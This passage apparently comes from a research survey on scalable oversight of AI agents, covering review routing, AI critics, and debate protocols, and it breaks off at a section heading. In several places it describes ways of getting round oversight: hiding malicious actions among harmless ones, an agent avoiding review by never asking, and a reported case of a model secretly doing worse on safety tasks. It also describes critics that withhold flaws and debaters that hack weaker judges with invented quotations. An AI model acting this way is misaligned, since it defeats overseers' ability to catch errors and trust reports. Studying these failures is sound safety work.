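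An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious system sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. Attacks on this system succeeded 40% of the time when the attacker used 50 harmless actions as cover. A system that sent only 26% of routine actions to the reviewer resisted the attack until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

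Fatigue adds to the insurer's cost per review. Suppose one more review tires the reviewer enough to raise their error rate on each of the next 100 claims by 0.02 percentage points. The expected loss is 100 × 0.0002 × 2,000 = 40, as much as the review itself costs. The review then costs 80 in total, and the break-even AI error rate rises from 5% to 7%.

There is less evidence from real reviewers. In He, Agarwal and colleagues' study, the load on code reviewers doubled, which shows how quickly demand can outgrow a fixed number of people, but load does not measure how many errors reviewers miss. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians' unaided accuracy did not decline over the session, so fatigue may take longer to appear than Turan's model assumes, or it may depend on the kind of work. A team can find its own limit by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in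 a shift.

The less accurate reviewers are, the more cases they have to take. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on any case it handles, and the target for the whole system is 76%. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time have to take 30% of the cases. If they are right only 80% of the time, they have to take 60%. That 10-point fall in accuracy doubles their workload, which could reduce their accuracy further.

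*READY or Not* (2026) reports a similar effect in an analysis of when companies can rely on AI agents. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At the lower rate, 311 of 496 policies met their requirements only by sending every case to a person, which means not deploying the agent at all. Among policies that let the agent decide any cases, none achieved a reliability above 77.5%. A company that guesses its own review success rate could easily be off by 10 points.

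### Systems that decide when to ask

Designers can train the agent itself to ask for help instead of using a separate router. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which the agent and a person choose at the same time. The agent either acts alone ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the person either lets it proceed ("trust") or steps in ("oversee"). The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

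They prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent benefits from acting alone more often, its doing so cannot make the person worse off. The main condition is that the game has a shared potential, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes strategy. The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward. They also assume that asking is a burden.

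In a simulated grid, the agent learned to ask near lava and the person learned to oversee there, which eliminated the safety violations. The researchers also report fewer violations in a test with software tools where a language model played the human. The result shows two learners can coordinate on when to ask, but the guarantee depends heavily on the agent and the person already having compatible incentives. If the agent chooses to act alone, the person's choice has no effect, so a system with its own aims could avoid oversight by never asking.

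*Calibrated Collective Oversight*, a method from the same researchers, does not leave this decision to the agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers, such as smaller models or simple safety rules, score each action the agent proposes. They compare these scores with those for a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The more an action's scores differ from the fallback's, the larger its penalty. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

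$$\text{agent's score} - \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

where λ sets how cautious the system is. After every action, the method observes whether a violation occurred and adjusts λ:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta \, (\text{violation} - \alpha)$$

Here *violation* is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe action, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and each safe action lowers it by 0.05. So 19 safe actions cancel one violation, which is how the method holds the average violation rate to one in 20.

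The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on software repairs and text-based games, the violation rates came close to their targets. In the software test, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. But the method needs a safe fallback, and someone or something has to recognise a violation soon after it happens. If a subtle flaw in the code goes unnoticed, the method counts the action as safe and becomes less cautious.

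The bound also applies only to the long-run average. A tolerance of one violation in 20 may be reasonable for untidy code, but the method would count deleting a customer database as one violation too. For actions like that, a designer would still need to require a person's approval every time.

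## Using AI critics to help people find errors

A person who approves an action, or receives a case from a router, still has to notice what is wrong with it. A critic helps by pointing out possible flaws for the person to confirm or dismiss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the example of a conference schedule in which Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. An organiser might take an hour to find this clash in a long schedule, but could confirm it in seconds once a critic pointed to the two entries.

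The premise fails when a critic has nothing compact to point to. A bug may depend on many lines of a program at once, so that explaining it takes almost as much work as finding it. Omissions are also difficult because there is no flawed passage to point to. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. Seven of the errors, all omissions, were missed by every AI system in the comparison. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader should ask whether they left out inconvenient results, but no system flagged this possibility.

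Saunders and colleagues note that when raters disagree on matters of value, it may be impossible to write an answer that nobody can fault, so a fair criticism doesn't settle whether the answer is bad. Some criticisms are also as hard to judge as the original question. An objection to a climate plan may depend on an economic forecast, which depends on predictions about the climate.

### How developers build and test a critic

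1. Developers collect outputs with known flaws. Some are mistakes that people have already caught in a model's work, and others are errors that people insert on purpose.
2. They train a model to describe the flaws, either on critiques that people wrote or on people's ratings of the model's own critiques.
3. Reviewers look for flaws in new outputs, some with the critic's help and some without.
4. Researchers count the flaws found, the false alarms and the time spent.

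*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) relied heavily on inserted errors. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had caught it in review. They tried to add bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

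Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to refer to. However, inserted bugs are on average more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot, so a critic's score on them may not carry over to ordinary work.

### What critics have caught

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries of short texts. People then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques on the screen. With help they wrote about 50% more criticisms and took only slightly longer.

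Some of the extra criticisms could have been wrong, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. But the task was fairly easy, and the researchers told reviewers to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so some of the benefit may have come from saving them reading.

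McAleese and colleagues tested a critic called CriticGPT on a harder task, reviewing Python code. It caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The paper's abstract says people wrote the competing critiques, but OpenAI's announcement says ChatGPT wrote them, so this figure is weak evidence that CriticGPT outperformed people.

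CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than the contractors did. When contractors worked from its critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. They mostly filtered the critic's output, which is useful but leaves the search for flaws almost entirely to the AI.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and judged 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters without critiques did so 6% of the time. This comparison combines two effects, because the critic selected the answers behind the 24% figure and its critiques also pointed raters to possible problems.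 McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on critic-assisted ratings, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would make the trained model better.

Later studies examined longer and more specialised work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. According to the summary in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes similar strengths and weaknesses in a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference. Respondents valued the AI reviews for catching technical errors that people had overlooked, but complained of nitpicking and misread papers.

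Planted errors may make critics look better than they are. The best system in Litvak's comparison caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. On SPOT, a 2025 collection of 91 errors that researchers had confirmed in their own published papers, no model caught more than 21.1%. The models in Litvak's comparison were newer, so better critics could explain part of the difference. Tests of AI critics, like tests of human reviewers, should use errors that resemble those in real work.

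### How false alarms affect the reviewer

Two measures describe a critic's accuracy. Recall is the share of real flaws that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real. Suppose 100 outputs include 10 with flaws, and a critic flags 8 of those along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 31%, because only 8 of its 26 flags are real.

A reviewer who follows up the flags will find nothing wrong about seven times out of ten. After a morning of this, many people would start to dismiss flags without looking. If this reviewer checks only half of them, chosen more or less at random, they will catch about four flaws. A more cautious critic might be the better choice:

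| | Sensitive critic | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 90 | 18 | 4 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | 31% | 60% |
| Flaws caught if the reviewer checks every flag | 8 | 6 |
| Flaws caught if the reviewer checks half the flags | 4 | 3 |

The cautious critic helps more than the sensitive one only if its better precision keeps the reviewer checking its flags. A reviewer who checks all of them catches six flaws, while one who has lost patience with the sensitive critic catches four.

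Reviewers can also trust a critic too much. Of the 74 outputs that the sensitive critic leaves unflagged, two are flawed. A reviewer who learns that unflagged work is nearly always sound may stop reading it and so miss those two.

Precision also falls as the system under review improves. If only 20 outputs in 1,000 are flawed and the sensitive critic's error rates stay the same, it will flag 16 flawed outputs and 196 sound ones, so its precision will drop to under 8%.

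Developers can adjust the balance. CriticGPT's search procedure generates many critiques and adds a bonus to each one's score for every passage it flags. A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI made this choice for the code reviewer in its Codex products. They want the reviewer to show a finding only if its expected value is positive:

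$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes of a developer's time later, checking a flag takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. At the sensitive critic's precision of 8 in 26, each flag saves 5 minutes on average. The break-even precision is about 23%, so if the critic's precision were 8%, it would waste more time than it saved.

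Trębacz and colleagues put precision first in critics that developers use, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. For critics that score a model's work during training, they instead try to catch as many mistakes as possible, since no person has to read the false alarms. They warn against using one critic for both jobs, because a model trained heavily against an over-sensitive critic may learn to write overcautious code.

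AI critics can work better when they have access to more evidence. OpenAI's code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the proposed change. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This rate is a convenient measure of the reviewer's usefulness in daily work, but developers sometimes make a change just to close a comment, and the rate doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

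### Showing people an agent's steps

A designer can also show people what an agent did and let them find the error themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a web-browsing agent in three studies of 12 people each.

In the first study, participants saw the agent's full record of actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the child's ticket price and had estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

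The second study compared three formats for summarising finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so these figures are only a rough guide. Participants' own explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of a sensible plan can hide a step that the agent executed badly.

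The researchers then built the checklist into the full record and compared it with the record alone. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. People who correctly rejected an answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few participants this could be chance. People who wrongly accepted an answer had an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. A row of green ticks seems to reassure people whether or not the answer is right. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand, so an automatic version might do worse.

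### Taking the judge to the point of disagreement

If two AI systems disagree, the point where their reasoning diverges is a good place to look for an error. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a procedure in which two AI consultants with different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each consultant can keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker model reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

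With this procedure, the judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate between the same consultants and 57.0% after reading two separate arguments. Judges working alone were right on about 20% of the questions. But the judge seldom had a disagreement to settle, because the consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. In the reported figures, the judge adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607.

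The judge's own view therefore had almost no effect on the result, so coupling was very weak even though accuracy rose. Always following the stronger consultant in each pair would have been right slightly more often, at 64.6%. If the consultants talk each other into a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, a judge who follows the consensus will repeat it. Only 12 discussions ended without agreement, so the study provides little evidence about whether a judge decides better when shown the crux of a disagreement. A designer could test this with human judges by stopping each discussion as soon as the consultants have identified the crux.

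### Checking one answer piece by piece

Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks an AI's answer must pass before a person who questions only that AI would be justified in accepting it. In their schedule example, the organiser lists every requirement, such as Lee's two sessions not overlapping. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. A passed check is evidence that the schedule is correct only because a faulty schedule has a known chance of failing, whatever the AI replies.

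The calculation allows for the person's own mistakes. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person performs correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that they do perform it correctly. In the worst case, every check they get wrong is a pass, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

$$1 - c(1 - q)$$

Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time and the person performs it correctly 90% of the time. A false claim then has at most a 55% chance of passing one check and a 2.8% chance of passing six. If the person made no mistakes, those limits would be 50% and 1.6%.

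But a person can also reject a correct answer by mistake. Even if the AI always supplies the right evidence, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53% chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of passing all six checks. Adding checks makes both false and true claims less likely to pass, so a review can have too many checks or too few.

Random checks are also weak when a single error could be anywhere. With 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Zhang and colleagues assume a limit of 20 checks. For a schedule, a short program that tests every requirement would work better.

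The method suits tasks where each small check covers much of the work. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a matrix product, a grid of numbers calculated from two other grids. A person can redo the whole multiplication, or run five quick random tests that each expose a wrong result at least half the time. Under their assumptions about human error, the risk of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% for the full multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests. The advantage depends on those assumptions, since the risk for the full multiplication would be at most 3.4% if it were half as demanding. The comparison was not tested on people, so nobody yet knows how reliably they would perform such checks.

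Ordinary questioning offers no such guarantee. In a simulation with models in both roles, a small Claude model challenged a larger one's answers however it liked. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted 15% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones, counting only answers that the larger model never changed. On harder expert questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval did not help identify right answers.

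### When the critic is part of the problem

A critic may have the same blind spots as the system it reviews, especially if both come from the same model, as OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer do. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written by Codex and 53% of its comments on human code. The reviewer also found more of the known bugs in human code. Trębacz and colleagues regard it as similarly effective on both, but shared blind spots would produce these differences. The differences could also arise because people and Codex make different kinds of mistakes, so the figures are inconclusive.

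Using several different critics helps because they miss different flaws. If two critics each catch 80% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of flaws, compared with 20% if they miss exactly the same ones. Litvak's results lie between these two cases. Pooling all the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, while running the same model three times found nothing new.

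Seven out of 100 errors were missed in all 11 results in Litvak's comparison. If the results had been independent and every error equally hard to find, the chance of an error being missed in all of them would have been about one in 6,500. The pooled reviews contained 3,641 comments, counting duplicates, or about 364 per paper. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms, and few editors would have time to check.

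Misleading criticism is harder to handle when it is persuasive. Saunders and colleagues warn that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a sound critique of a bad one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the verdicts wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. They often gave a wrong verdict a low agreement score without changing their own rating of the video, so counting only revised ratings would understate how many errors they noticed.

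A critic can make its claims easier to check by supplying evidence that the reviewer can test, such as an input that makes the program fail. The reviewer can run that input without judging how convincing the critic's explanation is. This works well for code, but a claim that an essay's argument is weak has no equivalent test. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also raises the concern that deferring to AI suggestions could make reviewers' opinions more alike. The AI reviews of Nature-family papers already overlapped with one another much more than the human reviews did.

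A critic could also leave out flaws it can detect. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research tasks. A reviewer who reads a short, confident critique cannot tell whether the critic found no other flaws or withheld some.

Saunders and colleagues devised a partial test of whether a model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out. They had a model write two answers, then chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, and the other used people's ratings of how severe the flaws it described were. If the estimates lead to better choices, the critiques have left something out. On summaries, the estimates did lead to better choices, and their advantage did not shrink in larger models.

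The gap can have an innocent cause, since a model may associate a writing style with careless work without identifying a specific error. The test would also miss a model that held back in both its estimates and critiques.

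## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

A critic needs a reason to search hard for flaws, and also a reason not to invent them. Debate tries to supply both by giving two AI systems opposite rewards, so that each gains from exposing the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train models, with these rules:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
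2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

The judge's verdicts shape the model's answers during training. The trained model can then answer questions without a debate, so its users may never see the arguments.

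The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth. The rules don't require either debater to defend a falsehood.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks the statement before it, so the debate follows one line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones, rather than listing everything that matters about the two places. A debater who abandons that line, for example by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, loses.

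A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. Judges may find this rule unnatural, because they may still be moved by one of the opponent's arguments after another has been refuted.

### How opponents narrow a dispute

Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, and she answers 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 upwards. The judge checks that these add up to 173. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to the second.

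Alice then divides the second half in the same way, and Bob again points to the part that is wrong. After ten exchanges they disagree about a single number, perhaps 1,001, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge finds that 1,001 is 7 times 143, and Bob wins.

Alice and Bob can narrow an argument of 1,024 steps in the same way. Alice states what the argument has established at the halfway point as well as at the end, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 steps to 512, then 256, and reaches one step after ten exchanges. Twenty exchanges would be enough for an argument of more than a million steps.

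Debate works better when debaters must stick to what they have said. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters, one honest and one dishonest, saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels that they chose to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Debate raised this to 74.4% when the dishonest debater could change its answer. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when that debater had to name its false digit at the start, so commitment accounted for about half of the total gain.

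### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues compare kinds of supervision to classes of problems in computer science. They model the human judge as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its workload grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle the problems in the class P alone. If one AI proposes an answer that the judge can check, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, which includes many scheduling problems. Each further turn of debate widens the range of problems the judge can settle.

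With polynomially many turns, optimal play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. They include perfect play in board games of limited length. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. In symbols, Alice's answer to a question *q* is right if

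$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

where *H* is the judge's verdict and the *x*'s are the debaters' statements. Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her.

The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best available statement, however much computation that takes. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error, and that a chain of statements and replies can reduce the question to something the judge can check with that procedure. Real debaters and judges don't meet these conditions, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The theorem does show that a judge's weakness doesn't in principle prevent it from supervising a much stronger system, which was far from obvious.

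### Flaws that neither side can find

The halving method assumes that Bob can tell which half of an argument is wrong. Suppose Alice gives an argument of 1,000 steps for a false conclusion. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion false and still have no idea which step fails. If he picks one at random, he will almost certainly pick a sound step and lose. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument. The judge can't just penalise long arguments, because an honest one could look the same.

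*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that finding a flawed part of an argument may be much harder than creating one. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, replied with a different game. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

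The estimator can now doubt a conclusion without finding the flaw. If it gives each of 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't tell which estimate to attack, so it gains nothing from the flaw being hard to find.

The same example shows the main weakness of this reply. If each step had a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 90% chance, so whether to believe the conclusion depends on a difference too small for anyone to estimate reliably. The guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the answer much. An honest prover may have to find a more stable argument with several independent lines of support, and for some true claims there may be no such argument.

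The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover by some factor, according to a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute. Developers could perhaps arrange this by giving the estimator more time to think. The practical evidence so far is discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the game and report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

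### How much of the debate the judge must read

Even a sound protocol would be useless if judging it took too long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the cost as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For a calculation made up of *s* simple logical operations, they prove that

$$\text{bits inspected} \leq \log_2 s + 3$$

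A calculation with 2<sup>20</sup> operations, or about a million, needs at most 23 bits. Doubling its size adds only one more.

This bound limits the number of queries, not the hours of work. A single bit could be the answer to a question that takes an expert a week, such as whether a particular experiment supports a particular conclusion. Each mistake also matters more when the outcome depends on so few judgements. If a debate depends on 23 judgements and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 79%.

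### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

Repeating the judgement or asking more people removes many independent mistakes, but not predictable ones. Suppose a judge always gets the same 10 steps of a 1,024-step argument wrong. If the disputed step were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong about 1% of the time. But Alice chooses where to put her false step, and if she knows which steps the judge gets wrong, she can choose one of those. The judge will then rule incorrectly even though Bob has honestly led the judge to the false step.

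Better debaters do not fix judge hacking, which exploits systematic errors in human judgement. The UK AI Security Institute lists such errors as a major problem for debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from researchers there, proposes changes to the protocol, but only as a partial remedy.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied this problem in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Irving and colleagues had already suggested using majority votes and giving more weight to people who judge well.

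A jury, like a set of critics, helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Model judges often make nearly the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models was right 89.61% of the time, which was 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model and took three times the computation.

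### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments had mixed results, which depended largely on what the judge could see. Most compared debate with consultancy, a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback in which the judge may question a single AI but hears no opponent. Many hid a short story from the judge but let the debaters show verified quotations from it, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about such stories. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters, as did Khan and colleagues in 2024 with AI debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that on tasks with no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Early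 attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) succeeded by having models debate copies of themselves.

### What debate did for human judges

Carro and colleagues' October 2026 experiment is the most useful recent test with people, because it recorded what they believed beforehand and withheld no information from them. It collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, on ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. They wrote each turn at the same time, so neither had the last word.

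Debate produced the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% described earlier, though that group had more room to improve because it began with more false beliefs. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance, although people became more confident. The debate group's final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's. Judging by the percentages, the groups probably had roughly 90 and 80 people, so this difference could also easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that people improved after reading a debate, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), a similar study of claims about COVID-19, found smaller gains among people who started out more accurate.

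Combining people's verdicts gave the best results. Carro and colleagues put participants into groups after the fact and counted their votes. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before. The two methods differed by only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence for weighting. After reading the debate, people gained nothing further from discussing it with one another.

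People were right more often when they were confident. In the pooled data from debate and deliberation, 61.3% of people's judgements after the debate were right, compared with 75% of the judgements they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident judgements made up 27.6% of the total. A developer could keep them as training data and collect more judgements on the rest.

### What debate did for model judges

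The same debates had very uneven effects on AI judges:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people more reliably than it helps weaker models. Even after the debate, however, people were far less accurate than GPT-5.2 had been before it. Most of the models already knew the relevant facts.

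The researchers tested whether debate could correct false beliefs by instructing models to believe something untrue about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the evidence was strong enough, so these results partly reflect how each model interpreted its instructions.

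Juries of models worked only under narrow conditions. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in even when they were right. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those panels also had varied personas, so the gain can't be attributed to the mix of models alone. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference in any version, consistent with the warning by Voudouris and colleagues that a larger jury does not help when its members share a bias.

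### Training a model through debate

None of these debaters had been trained on the judge's verdicts, although such training is the purpose of the original proposal. Kenton and colleagues tested it in August 2026 by training a single Gemini model to play two roles. Alice solved a maths problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether her final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

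At its peak, debate training reached 74.7% accuracy on new problems, against 72.6% for the single-player baseline, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and 77.3% for training on verified answers. The 45% gap recovery mentioned earlier comes from these figures:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The difference between the two models after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. The baseline model learned to fool the judge and became less accurate, while the debate model held its accuracy and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate is therefore much safer to use when there is no answer key to show when training should stop.

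Two simpler remedies performed worse than the baseline. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps, intended to make her work easier to check, lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later. The opponent seems to have helped in a way that clearer presentation did not.

### Why the critiques needed word limits

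In early runs without a word limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge's tendency to believe longer critiques. His critiques grew much longer, and he began to win almost every debate. When Bob wins regardless of the solution, Alice gets almost the same reward for a right answer as for a wrong one, so she has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted points for exceeding them. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers add a restriction like this.

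The limit may leave Bob without room to explain a subtle error, and it didn't make him honest. One version of his instructions was to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only for defeating Alice. By late in training he rarely conceded, and he had learned to complain about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems.

Bob's behaviour was worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge, where a reply made no difference.

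### When critics learned to exploit the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, used a similar game and found that the judge's decisions got worse. A Qwen model wrote and criticised solutions to competition maths problems, and a smaller Llama model judged them. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, for instance calling a correct answer incomplete and insufficient as a proof. In the longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

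Even so, the solutions themselves became more accurate, and more so than with consultancy. Training can improve solutions even when the judge's individual verdicts are too unreliable to trust. If the judge rejects 95% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive five times as much reward on average, and training can use that difference. The results come from a single run of each protocol, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy.

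### Debate as a source of better labels

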